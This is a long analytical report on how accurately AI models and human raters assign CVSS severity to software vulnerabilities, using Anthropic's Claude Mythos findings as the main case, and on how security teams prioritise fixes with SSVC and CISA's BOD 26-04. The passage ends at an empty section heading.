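Anthropic's April figures, as reported by the AI vendor WaveSpeedAI, measure exact agreement on a small set. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie call the 89% figure impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic hadn't said how often the model flagged sound code as flawed.

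The May result depends on the denominator. The 1,094 confirmed ratings are 62% of all the findings the reviewers assessed but 69% of the 1,587 that Anthropic says were real. The 69% figure better measures the accuracy of the severity ratings, because false findings have no correct severity.

Echo, a software supply chain company, applied a stricter test, under which a Critical downgraded to High counts as a mistake rather than a confirmation, as it does in the May figures. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that only one of Claude's eight Critical ratings held. Echo's totals and the published verdicts on two of the flaws allow only one breakdown. Of the eight Criticals, one held, five became High, one became Medium and one became Low. Of the 15 Highs, ten held and five became Medium. By the May standard, 16 of the 23 findings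 that Claude had rated High or Critical (70%) were confirmed at that level, almost the same share as in May.

The November figures are harder to reconcile with May. Anthropic publishes the full comparison between Claude and the firms:

| Claude's rating | Firm: Critical | Firm: High | Firm: Medium | Firm: Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
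| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The firms confirmed 96% of Claude's High and Critical ratings at High or above, compared with 69% in May. A better model may explain some of this, but which findings were included explains much more. In May, reviewers had already moved 493 real findings below High, but the November table contains only 57 such cases. Unless the firms later changed their ratings or Anthropic merged findings, at least 436 of the May downgrades are missing from the table. Since Anthropic gives priority to reporting severe findings, a finding that Claude rated High and a firm rated Low is less likely to be on the ledger. The 88% describes findings that had mostly passed a severity filter, so it probably overstates how well the model rates severity.

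Even in this favourable sample, Claude's severity rating was higher than the firm's more often than it was lower (169 cases against 56). The firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of its 302 Critical ratings, and the rest account for most of the cases where Claude rated higher. Of the 55 findings that the firms rated Low, Claude had rated 27 Low and 26 High or Critical. This level of agreement is far better than one in 25, but Low is still Claude's weakest level.

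If the right survival rate for Criticals were 56% everywhere, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that at most one of Echo's eight would survive. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation, and the choice of assessor probably matters. Maintainers set many of the ratings in Echo's comparison, and they know their product's rules better than an outside firm does. They also have some reason to prefer a lower rating. Anthropic says that maintainers apply rules Claude can't see, and that the firms' ratings tend to be lower because the firms take that context into account. Its disclosure policy is generally to defer to the maintainer in a disagreement. Readers can filter the findings on Anthropic's page by the maintainer's rating, but the page has no table comparing maintainers' ratings with Claude's or the firms'.

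### Temporal and MinIO

Temporal is a server program that runs long business processes for many users, each with a separate area called a namespace. Claude found that the server checks one namespace identifier in a request but then acts, with administrator powers, on a second one that it never checks. Somebody in one namespace could therefore delete work in another. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) records a Critical rating from Claude and none from a firm. Claude had only read the code, and nobody had reproduced the attack when the report went out.

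Temporal's maintainers rated the flaw 2.3, or Low. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026), the attacker needs write permission in their own namespace and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's processes. The server must also let its internal components act across namespaces, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2026-5199* (2026). The published score is also based on the assumption that the attacker can't read any data.

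The size of the drop depends partly on the CVSS version. The 2.3 is a version 4.0 score, and the closest equivalent metric values in version 3.1 give 4.2 or 4.9, depending on Scope. Both are Medium, which is still two levels below Claude's rating. A customer might also dispute the Low rating, because the flaw affected Temporal's own cloud service, where different customers' namespaces can share a system.

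MinIO stores files across a group of servers. Its flaw resembles Folio's: a request with "../" in it returns files from outside the storage folders. According to the vulnerability database Vulners, Claude rated it Critical, the outside firm High and the maintainers Medium. NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* explains the lower rating. The attacker must already hold the secret token that gives full control of the storage system, and can only read files. These conditions match the last row of the invented example, and the flaw gets the same score, 4.9, under version 3.1.

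Overlooking the token doesn't fully explain the Critical rating. Even if no token were needed, a flaw that only lets an attacker read data would score 7.5, or 8.6 if Scope changes, both below Critical. To reach Critical under CVSS version 3.1, Claude must also have assumed that the attacker could change data or disrupt the service, perhaps by using a password found in one of the files. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this. The security company VulnCheck complains that the ledger omits the CVSS answers behind its ratings, so readers can't tell what inflated them.

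The maintainers' Medium rating is also open to dispute. According to GitLab's advisory, MinIO's official container package used to run with full system rights by default, and an attacker could then read password files and access tokens from across the host. The damage could therefore be much worse in one installation than in another. Anthropic withdrew its report on 19 August 2026, but the CVE record still stands. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026) records the withdrawal without giving a reason.

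### What upward errors do to a queue

Rating a flaw too high seems safer than rating it too low, as long as the team has time for everything marked Critical. Treating a Medium flaw as Critical wastes some time, which is less harmful than the break-in that could follow from treating a Critical flaw as Medium.

Suppose a team has 100 findings, of which 10 are truly Critical, 30 High, 40 Medium and 20 Low. One tool makes random errors, rating 20% of findings a level too high and 20% a level too low, wherever such a level exists. Another tool errs only upwards, rating 40% of findings a level too high where a higher level exists. Both get about a third of the findings wrong.

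| | Random errors | Upward errors |
|---|---|---|
| Findings rated Critical | 14 | 22 |
| Truly Critical findings among them | 8 | 10 |
| Truly Critical findings the team reaches if it has time for 10 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

If the team had time to examine 22 findings, it would be better off with the upward errors, because it would reach all ten Critical flaws instead of eight or nine. If it had time for only 10, it would miss more than a fifth of the Critical flaws it would have reached without those errors. In Anthropic's November figures, the firms confirmed 170 of Claude's 302 Criticals. A team that examined 170 of the 302 in no particular order would reach about 96 of the confirmed ones.

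When an AI tool overrates flaws, it can distort the order of the review queue in two ways. The scale stops at Critical, so overrated flaws end up with the same rating as flaws that are actually critical. The size of the error also varies with how a report is written, so a dramatic report about a minor flaw can rank above a dry report about a serious one. The order would stay the same only if the tool raised every score by the same amount and the scale had no upper limit.

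Random errors are also easier to reduce, because a team can ask for several ratings and take the middle one. If a High finding has a 40% chance of a wrong rating, and errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, taking the middle of three ratings lowers that chance to 21%. If the errors are independent but always too high, the chance falls only to 35%, and if the same sentence misleads the model every time, it doesn't fall at all. Repetition could also reduce some of Claude Mythos Preview's errors, since Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* reports different severity rankings from the same prompt.

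### Correcting a known bias

If a team knows that a model rates too high, it could simply mark the ratings down. The two sets of Critical ratings allow a test of the plainest correction, which is to treat every Critical from Claude as a High:

| Claude's Critical ratings | Correct as they stand | Correct if changed to High |
|---|---|---|
| Echo's 8 | 1 | 5 |
| The 302 on the November ledger | 170 | 110 |

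The same correction helps in one sample but does harm in the other, where it would also hide 170 flaws that the firms consider Critical. A team would have to measure the bias against its own reviewers' ratings of its own findings, and repeat the measurement whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of software changed.

A more careful correction replaces the label with probabilities. Based on the November figures, a flaw that Claude rates "Critical" has a 56% chance of being Critical, 36% of being High, 3% of being Medium and 5% of being Low. A manager can use these probabilities to estimate how many of next month's Critical ratings are likely to be correct, but an analyst can't use them to identify which ones. Temporal's flaw and a true emergency are both marked "Critical", so any adjustment to the label affects them equally.

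Training a model on past ratings also leaves much of the problem unsolved. Feng and colleagues raised the accuracy of a small model to 56.25%, but this figure is optimistic because they chose the training settings using the test reports. The model that Dixit and colleagues trained on two years of NVD ratings still scored flaws 0.33 points too high on average and recognised only 11.4% of Low ones. When they gave rare ratings more weight in training a simpler classifier, the share of Low flaws it recognised rose from 6.2% to 19.2%, but the share of Critical flaws it recognised fell from 73.3% to 57.1%.

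The missing fact can separate the two flaws marked "Critical", so it helps to let the model mark which fact is missing. When Feng and colleagues allowed "undetermined" as an answer, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model both used it for the attack vector and the required privileges on all three reports about library code, where the answers depend on the program that calls the library. Three reports are too few to show that models will do this reliably. But when a model answers "undetermined", a program can calculate the score for each possible answer. If the Folio report doesn't specify whether the download page needs a login, the score is 6.5 with a login and 7.5 without one, and an analyst can settle the rating by trying to open the page without an account.

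## How consistent human severity ratings are

Accuracy figures for AI severity ratings come from comparing a model's rating with a person's. If two people rate the same flaw differently, some of the model's apparent errors are disagreements among people, which only human opinion can settle. According to NIST (2022), the US standards agency that runs the NVD, no ground truth has been available for CVSS, so the experts who maintain its formulas rely on their own opinion.

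### What 196 raters disagreed about

After surveying 18 experienced raters, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four security issues each from short descriptions. The study focused on three of the eight CVSS questions (attack vector, user interaction and scope) because experienced raters had said these often cause arguments, and because answering them depends less on knowing the product than answering the other five.

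| Flaw | Question | Raters' answers | Answer based on CVSS's official examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed image in a PDF, opened in Chrome | Attack vector | About 70% Network, 30% Local | Network |
| Malformed image in a PDF, opened in Adobe Acrobat | Attack vector | About 60% Local, 40% Network | Local |
| Banking app that doesn't check whether it is talking to the real server | Attack vector | About 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | Network |
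| Cross-site scripting through a prepared link | User interaction | 76% Required | Required |
| Cross-site scripting stored on a page | User interaction | 58% Required | Required |
| Five of the flaws | Scope | About 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed | Changed for two, Unchanged for three |

The two PDF flaws are almost the same, but their official ratings differ because CVSS classifies Acrobat as a local program that opens a file, wherever the file came from. That difference alone lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.8.

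In the stored scripting flaw, the attacker's code runs for anybody who opens the page. Some raters said this requires interaction because the victim has to open the page. Others said it doesn't, because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything. Both groups understood the attack but disagreed about what "interaction" means.

Raters split about 60 to 40 on Scope, both when the official answer was Changed and when it was Unchanged. Their answers therefore depended heavily on how each rater reads the question and hardly at all on the flaw. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

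### The same people nine months later

Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants each rated two of the same issues again, mixed in with two new to them. Participants changed the severity level in 51 (43%) of the 118 repeated ratings. The study's summary says that 68% of these users gave different severity ratings. The detailed counts fit only if 68% is the share of people who changed at least one of their two ratings, rather than the share of ratings that changed.

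The counts also imply that 29 people changed one rating and 11 changed both. Chance would produce almost exactly these numbers if every rater were equally likely to change a rating, so a few careless people can't explain the result.

Of the ratings that changed, 27 rose and 24 fell, so averaging several ratings should help more with people than with AI models.

Raters would probably change their scores less often for a typical flaw, because Wunder and colleagues picked the Acrobat flaw and the stored scripting flaw for the second survey after raters had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws. The other two issues, a server that reveals its version number and a missing protection on a login cookie, do no harm by themselves, and some raters thought CVSS shouldn't cover them at all. But ratings of those two changed about as often as ratings of the real vulnerabilities.

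The two disputed questions, user interaction and Scope, can't explain all the changes either. If the other six questions are answered as NVD answered them, the stored scripting flaw scores between 4.6 and 6.4, which is Medium, however those two are answered. But 13 of 32 people moved it to another level, so they must have departed from NVD on at least one of the other six.

### Experience, documentation and time

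Neither years of work with CVSS nor people's own estimates of how well they knew the official documents made a measurable difference to how many of the disputed questions they answered correctly. People who said they consult those documents while rating scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, though this may be because careful people are more likely to look things up. The best predictor was a test of seven rules from the documents. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in scores.

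Around 30% of the participants had never read the official documents. In the test, 38% correctly answered that the availability metric covers only the running of the service, as the guide defines it, while 57% said it also covers data.

The median time for a rating at work was five minutes, and the median rater did ten a week. The final analysis doesn't include time spent as a factor, so the study doesn't show whether slower rating would be more consistent.

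Experience helped somewhat in an earlier experiment. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2020) gave 73 people 90 minutes to rate 30 vulnerabilities from their CVE descriptions in *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments*. None had used version 3 of CVSS before. The answer key came from the expert group that maintains CVSS, and the experiment left out the Scope metric because even that group was debating it.

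Security professionals and students with security training had error rates about 20% lower than computer science students without that training. The professionals were more accurate than the trained students only on user interaction. Among the 13 professionals who described their background, those with more years in security tended to make fewer errors on user interaction and required privileges, but not on the other five metrics. This result comes from few people and covers only two metrics, so it doesn't really contradict the larger survey.

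Most errors were small, such as choosing Low instead of None, and the final scores were usually close to the experts'. People new to the system can therefore get roughly the right score even when they give several wrong answers.

### Where the NVD and suppliers differ

Comparisons with the NVD show similar disagreement. In a 2015 survey by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, 384 people rated ten flaws each, and 38% of their ratings fell in a different severity level from the NVD's. They used version 2 of CVSS, which has only three severity levels, so more ratings would have matched by chance than would today.

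The NVD also records where its answers differ from software suppliers' answers. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation* (2026) covers 40 vulnerabilities in software from Apache, which oversees many open-source server programs. Apache and the NVD's analysts agreed on 256 of 320 answers (80%), but they agreed on all eight answers for only six of the 40 vulnerabilities.

The scores differ most on CVE-2024-39887. Apache said that the attacker needs an ordinary account and can do only limited harm to confidentiality, which gives a score of 4.3 (Medium). The NVD's analyst found no mention of an account or of any limit on the harm, and scored it 9.8 (Critical).

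The NVD gives a reason for nearly every difference, and most of the differences come from missing information. In 40 of the 64, the analyst chose the more severe answer because the available information lacked details that would have justified a milder one. In another 13, the analyst couldn't tell whether Scope had changed and chose Unchanged, the milder answer.

Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat made the same complaint to CyberScoop, saying that the NVD had only 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 vulnerabilities a year and rated everything at its worst case. As a supplier, Red Hat has some interest in lower scores, but Apache's record mostly supports him.

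### What this does to measurements of AI

Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, rate ten flaws, and a useless model rates everything Medium.

| Flaws | Ana | Ben | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | High | High | Medium |
| 3 and 4 | High | Medium | Medium |
| 5 to 8 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 9 and 10 | Medium | High | Medium |

Ana and Ben agree on six of the ten flaws, and the model agrees with each of them on six. If a test used Ana's ratings as the answer key, Ben and the model would both score 60%.

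Chance-corrected agreement separates them. Ana and Ben each rate 40% of the flaws High and 60% Medium, so if they handed out those ratings at random they would still agree 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that two raters actually achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

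Ana and Ben's kappa is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.17, which is poor. The model's kappa with either of them is 0, because it matches them 60% of the time and would do so by chance. Wunder and colleagues used a similar measure, which is near 0 when answers are as scattered as random picks and 1 when everyone agrees. For Scope, it was below 0.1 on all five flaws.

A good model could score above 60% in this example, but its average agreement with the two analysts could not exceed 80%. It could match both analysts on the six flaws they agree on, but at most one of them on each of the four they dispute. In general, if two raters agree on a share *a* of flaws, no model's average agreement with them can exceed (1 + *a*)/2.

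A model could also beat Ben's score just by learning Ana's habits. *High Accuracy, Low Understanding* (Airey, 2026) investigates this danger by testing whether models trained on CVSS ratings rely on relevant evidence or on accidental patterns in the data.

A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison. GPT-5 averages about 79% on individual CVSS answers, while Apache, which knows its own software, matches the NVD on only 80%. The two figures cover different vulnerabilities, so they don't show that GPT-5 is as good as Apache. But they suggest that a model with all of Apache's knowledge could still score about 80% if it were graded against the NVD's answers.

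The best result on the 240 Huntr bug bounty reports, 49.58%, is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two people would agree on their severity. Feng and colleagues looked for a second published rating for only four of the reports, and in three cases it differed from the first. In the repeat survey, which used a different set of flaws from the Huntr reports, people matched their own earlier severity level 57% of the time.

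Claude's 88% agreement with outside firms holds up better. Rating every finding High would have matched the firms 65% of the time, but the published counts give a kappa of 0.78, which is strong agreement. However, most of the findings had passed a severity filter, and the figure would be inflated if reviewers saw Claude's rating before choosing their own.

Random disagreement among human raters can't explain the models' upward bias. If the people who make an answer key err in both directions, an unbiased model should appear to rate too high about as often as too low. The models in the Huntr test rated too high far more often than too low.

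### Would people who know the product agree?

One objection to these studies is that they test people under poor conditions. Participants had a short description, a few minutes and no access to the software. Wunder and colleagues accept that raters at work usually know much more about a vulnerability. Several people are usually involved too, and 55% of participants said colleagues always or often review their scores. A company's published rating may therefore be more consistent than one person's answer in a survey.

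The reply is convincing for questions about facts. Folio's maintainers know whether the download page needs a login, and someone who has only read the CVE description may not. Apache's disagreements with the NVD are mostly about facts like this.

Missing facts are a much weaker explanation for disagreement on the questions that split the 196 raters. The researchers picked those questions because they depend little on the product, and most participants found the descriptions clear. Knowing everything about Folio wouldn't tell a maintainer whether opening a page counts as user interaction. Missing facts also don't easily explain the results of the repeat survey, since each person had the same description both times, although they may have filled its gaps differently.

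More context can make rating harder. In *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics*, 29 master's students adjusted scores to an organisation's security requirements. They found the guidelines significantly harder to apply to a network divided into separate zones than to a simple one. Real networks are often divided this way, so a rater who uses knowledge of the network may also make more mistakes.

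### Reducing the disagreement

The remedy depends on whether people disagree about a fact or about a definition.

| Dispute about Folio | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the download page need a login? | Fact | Opening the page without an account |
| A client hides code in a document's title, and it runs when another client opens the list. Is that user interaction? | Definition | A rule (CVSS's examples say yes) |
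| A client can delete documents, but Folio keeps running. Is that a loss of availability? | Definition | A rule (CVSS's guide says no) |

Written rules work best for definitions. The answers to many of the disputed questions are already in the CVSS documentation, but they are spread over three documents that raters seldom open. A team could copy the relevant answers onto a single page, with an example from its own product for each.

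Shared written rules may help people rate severity consistently. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system for AI agents, using the same written rules after two practice examples. They answered the individual questions, and the score was calculated from their answers. Pairs of raters reached the same severity level 92.3% of the time. That figure isn't corrected for chance, and there was no comparison group without the rules, so the agreement can't all be attributed to them.

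Highlighting the important words in a description seems less useful. *Tool-Assisted CVSS Vulnerability Scoring* (2026) tested a tool that does this with 389 people recruited online. The tool helped with some metrics and types of flaw but didn't consistently improve accuracy. It could also make people more confident, which is a drawback when their answers are no better. Practice improved their later ratings.

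Having two people rate the same vulnerability without seeing each other's answers exposes both kinds of disagreement. The raters should compare their eight answers as well as the final scores, because different answers can give the same score. This also exposes people who choose answers to get the score they want. One survey participant chose "Physical" as the attack vector just to force a Low rating.

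A second rater won't catch a mistake that most people make. If two people from the survey answered the availability question independently, they would both be wrong about 33% of the time and both right about 14% of the time. When both were wrong, the team would see agreement and move on, whereas a written rule would correct them both.

**Marking missing facts as unknown**, as Feng and colleagues let AI models do, would also help human raters. At present, two raters who guess differently appear to disagree about the flaw, although neither knows the answer. If the NVD's analyst had been able to mark the privileges and the harm in CVE-2024-39887 as unknown, readers would have seen what to ask Apache instead of a score of 9.8.

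The same records would make a better test for an AI model. Two people could rate a sample independently, then resolve their disagreements by looking up missing facts and applying written rules. The team would then score the model against the agreed ratings. It should also keep each person's original ratings and score them the same way, to show how well a person does on the same test.

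## Deciding what to fix first

A security team can't decide which flaw to fix first from severity scores alone, even if raters agree on every score, because severity leaves out whether anyone is likely to attack and what the organisation uses the affected system for.

### Why severity gives a poor order of work

Attackers exploit very few published flaws. Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes* cites VulnCheck, which tracked every CVE from 2025 and found that attackers had exploited about 1% of them. Older estimates are higher, and *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 2% to 7%. Attackers have had years to exploit the older flaws, which probably explains part of the difference.

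Suppose a company has 1,000 open flaws, of which 400 are rated High or Critical, and attackers will eventually use 10. If the company fixes the 400 first, at least 390 of those repairs will stop no attack, and some of the 10 may be among the 600 flaws left for later. In June 2026, for example, the US government listed a flaw in Cisco's network-management software as exploited, although it scores only 6.5 (Medium), according to ENKVA's *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026).

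The 390 repairs aren't all wasted, since nobody knows in advance which ten flaws matter, and the 1% figure counts only attacks that somebody noticed. But a team that can't fix everything needs to consider more than severity when deciding what to fix first.

### What else the team needs to know

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Have attackers already used the flaw? | A public catalogue kept by the US government |
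| Are they likely to use it soon? | EPSS, a public forecast |
| Does the vulnerable code run here? | The organisation's inventory and running systems |
| Who can reach it? | The organisation's network |
| What would an attack cost? | The people who run the service |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since 2021. A listing is strong evidence of attacks, but CISA makes mistakes. Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week* (2026) reports that the researcher Brian Martin documented entries CISA had quietly removed. One was for a fabricated CVE, another resulted from a typing error, and Microsoft confirmed that nobody had ever exploited a third. The absence of a listing is much weaker evidence that there have been no attacks, because CISA can list a vulnerability only after someone has detected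 an attack on it.

EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will use a given CVE within the next 30 days. The machine-learning model uses more than 1,000 data points, including social media activity and the release of attack tools. Its fourth version appeared in March 2025. If a team has 200 flaws that each score 1%, and the scores are accurate, it should expect attackers to use about two of them in the next 30 days, though not necessarily against its own organisation. The scores can't show which two flaws attackers will use or whether they will target this organisation.

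Both sources cover only flaws that have a CVE record, and a new finding from an AI scanner doesn't have one. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes a study by the security company Tuskira, which found that about 95% of the flaws Anthropic's programme reported in spring 2026 had no public advisory at the time of the study. A maintainer with 45 new findings therefore has to rank them using severity, exploitability and knowledge of how people use the program.

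An organisation that runs the software can narrow the work much further using facts about its own systems. Tuskira gives the example of a company with 1,200 copies of the web server nginx and a critical flaw in one of its modules. The company rules out the copies that lack the module, have the feature switched off, use safe settings or can't be reached from the internet. That leaves three copies that anyone can reach without logging in and that have no firewall to filter web requests. The company fixes those three immediately and records why the others can wait. The numbers are illustrative. A firewall is the least reliable reason to delay a fix, because an attacker may find a way past it.

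The value of the system matters as much as its exposure. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* cites an analysis by XM Cyber and the Cyentia Institute of more than 60 million exposures, which found that 75% of them didn't put a critical asset at risk. XM Cyber sells this kind of analysis. Someone also has to decide which assets are critical before anyone can calculate such a figure.

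### One flaw in two organisations

CISA and Carnegie Mellon University developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to combine some of these facts into a decision. An analyst answers a few questions, and a decision tree turns the answers into an action. CISA's version has four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | None; a public proof of concept; active attacks |
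| Automatable: can attackers reliably automate every step up to and including the exploit? | No; Yes |
| Technical impact: how much of the system does the attacker control or expose? | Partial; Total |
| Mission and wellbeing: how much harm would the organisation and people suffer? | Low; Medium; High |

The tree leads to one of four actions. "Track" means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and "Track*" means the same with closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing it sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leadership and fixing it as soon as possible.

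Suppose attackers have started to exploit Folio's "../" flaw. The museum uses Folio to share press photographs on an internal network, and the clinic uses it to send laboratory results to patients over the internet.

1. **Exploitation.** The answer is "active" for both, because the attacks are public knowledge.
2. **Automatable.** The attacker needs a client account. The museum's staff create accounts by hand and outsiders can't reach the server, so the museum answers No. Anyone with an email address can register at the clinic, so a script could create an account and carry out the attack. The clinic answers Yes.
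3. **Technical impact.** The answer is "partial" for both if the operating system keeps Folio away from most other files on the server.
4. **Mission and wellbeing.** The museum answers Low, since the photographs will be public anyway. The clinic answers High, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a patient's test results.

CISA's tree gives Track for the museum and Act for the clinic, although both run the same code with the same CVSS score.

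The clinic's result depends heavily on two of its answers. CISA publishes a single answer about automation for each CVE, and it might choose No because most organisations create Folio accounts by hand. A manager at the clinic might also choose Medium for the last question. SSVC defines High as irreversible harm to the organisation's functions or to human health, and people can disagree about whether a leaked HIV test meets that definition. With active attacks and partial impact, the tree gives these results:

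| | Mission and wellbeing: Medium | Mission and wellbeing: High |
|---|---|---|
| Automatable: No | Track | Attend |
| Automatable: Yes | Attend | Act |

The clinic could therefore fix the flaw tonight or in next month's routine update, depending on one fact about its registration page and one judgement about its patients. It can establish the fact by testing, but it should make the judgement before it has a particular flaw to fix, for the same reason that raters need written definitions of severity.

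### A rule with one local question

The US government has made a simpler rule compulsory for its civilian agencies. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for fixing a flaw by four yes-or-no questions: whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and whether the exploit gives them total control. Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use.

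According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the agency publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE. The organisation answers only the one about exposure. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes how the 16 possible combinations lead to five deadlines:

| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | In the KEV catalogue and gives total control |
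| 3 days | Not in the catalogue, but exposed, automatable and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue |
| 60 days | Not exposed, automatable, gives partial control |
| Next major upgrade | The answer to all four questions is no |

According to ENKVA's newsletter, the strictest deadline results from four bad answers, but Tenable says it is enough for a flaw to be listed in KEV and give an attacker total control, even on an internal system. The first deadlines under the directive fit Tenable's account better. CISA gave agencies three days to fix a flaw in a web-hosting plug-in that gave attackers full control of a server, but only if they already had access to it. It gave them two weeks to fix the Cisco flaw, which also requires a login but only lets an attacker write files.

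The directive makes prioritisation easy to automate, but it leaves out the value of the system. Under a rule like this, the museum and the clinic would probably both get two weeks to fix the Folio flaw if CISA decided that attackers couldn't automate the attack. The deadlines are maximums, so the clinic could still fix it tonight, but the rule wouldn't require that.

Most of the benefit comes from the fixes agencies can postpone. In CISA's first analysis, which covered one large agency, only 1% of the flaws found on the agency's systems fell into the three-day category, and more than 60% could wait for the next major upgrade.

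### How language models did on SSVC

Al Haddad and colleagues tested whether language models could answer the SSVC questions. They gave 384 published vulnerabilities to four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They tried 12 prompt styles, told the models that they worked for one of three organisations, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 165,888 queries. The models answered the four questions, and an ordinary program then applied the decision tree.

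The table shows the best result for each question. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Question | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 |
| Automatable | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and wellbeing | 0.43 |

Gemini achieved all four of these scores. Prompts with worked examples generally did better than prompts that only asked the model to reason carefully.

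The models tended to overstate how urgent flaws were. All four chose an action that was too strong more often than one that was too weak, and three chose one that was too strong more often than the correct one. This matches the upward bias in AI severity ratings. Gemini, the exception, chose the correct action in about 22,200 of its 41,472 queries (54%) and one that was too strong in about 11,900 (29%), but it also chose actions that were too weak more often than any other model. The published results give the direction of errors only for the final action, so they don't show which of the four questions made it too strong.

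Gemini's 54% is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct action was usually Track. When the models chose actions for the organisation with the most at stake, their chance-corrected agreement with the answer key was 0.06 to 0.10, which is close to guessing. DeepSeek did better when the measure gave partial credit for near misses.

The answer key may partly explain the low score for mission and wellbeing. CISA's data has no answers to this question, so the researchers invented three organisations and gave every flaw at each one the same correct answer: High for a country's only power company, Medium for a supermarket chain and Low for a small town's leisure centre. But a flaw in the power company's photo-sharing program wouldn't endanger the electricity supply, so a model that sensibly answered Low would have lost marks.

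The high score for exploitation has a different weakness. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that the models did well because their training data probably included similar records. A model can use reports of an attack in its training data to answer correctly without being able to judge a new flaw. CISA also publishes its answers to the first three questions, so a model would be more useful for findings without a CVE record yet, which this test didn't cover.

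Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. There is little newer evidence. Ullah and colleagues' November 2026 review covers 23 studies, seven of them on prioritisation, but none of the studies is presented as a test of SSVC. They also found that no study had tested the models' explanations on human analysts. They recommend a trial in which models rank flaws published after their training, analysts check the results, and the researchers report the cost.

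A newer model would probably follow the definitions better and overstate problems less often. Someone at the clinic would still have to tell it that anyone can register there and what a leak would do to patients.

### What to automate and what someone must answer for

Much of the work of prioritisation consists of looking things up and applying a rule. A program can do this for thousands of flaws, and repeat it whenever a fact changes:

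| A program can do this | Someone must answer for this |
|---|---|
| Check the KEV catalogue and EPSS every day | Deciding how much an attack on each system would matter |
| Match new CVEs to the software the organisation runs | Setting the rule and its deadlines |
| Test which servers the internet can reach | Leaving a known flaw unfixed |
| Apply the written rule and calculate a deadline | Taking a service down |
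| Warn the team when a deadline moves | Making an exception to the rule |

Most of the left-hand column doesn't require a language model, because once the answers exist, a short program applies SSVC or CISA's directive without error. A model is more useful for reading material that has no fixed format. Ray Carney of Tenable told the CVE Program's forum that AI may help more by connecting CVE records with information about threats and exposure than by finding more flaws.

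Someone with authority over whatever might be lost has to decide the items in the right-hand column. Suppose attackers are using the Folio flaw and no patch exists yet. The clinic can leave the server running, which puts test results at risk. It can switch the server off, which delays results and could harm a patient who needs treatment. Or it can stop new patients from registering, which makes an automated attack much harder but turns those patients away. A program can list these options and estimate their effects, but a person responsible for the patients has to decide which harm to accept.

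An AI system may turn out to make such choices better than a tired manager at midnight. That would justify relying on its recommendations, but it wouldn't make the system responsible for the result. If a patient asks why the clinic left the server on, the clinic has to answer, and the company that supplied the system probably won't.

People can remain responsible without approving each case separately. When CISA decided that the lowest-risk flaws could wait for the next upgrade, it accepted the risk from more than 60% of the flaws at one agency without anyone looking at them individually. This is efficient, but a mistake in the rule affects every flaw it covers, so people should spend far longer checking the rule than the ten minutes they might spend on one exception.

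A rule also needs a default for when a fact is missing. FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless the providers have evidence otherwise. This default will create extra urgent work, but it also gives providers a reason to find the evidence. Under CISA's directive, a gap in an agency's inventory has the opposite effect, because a public server that nobody has recorded as public will get too long a deadline.

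Patching too quickly can also do harm. For the most dangerous flaws, CISA requires agencies to check whether attackers have already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA advises agencies to collect evidence before installing the patch, and to do both within 24 hours of the KEV listing. A program that patches and restarts a server at once could erase traces of an attack from the server's memory, and the clinic might then never learn whose results the attackers had read.

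### A duty that stays with the manufacturer

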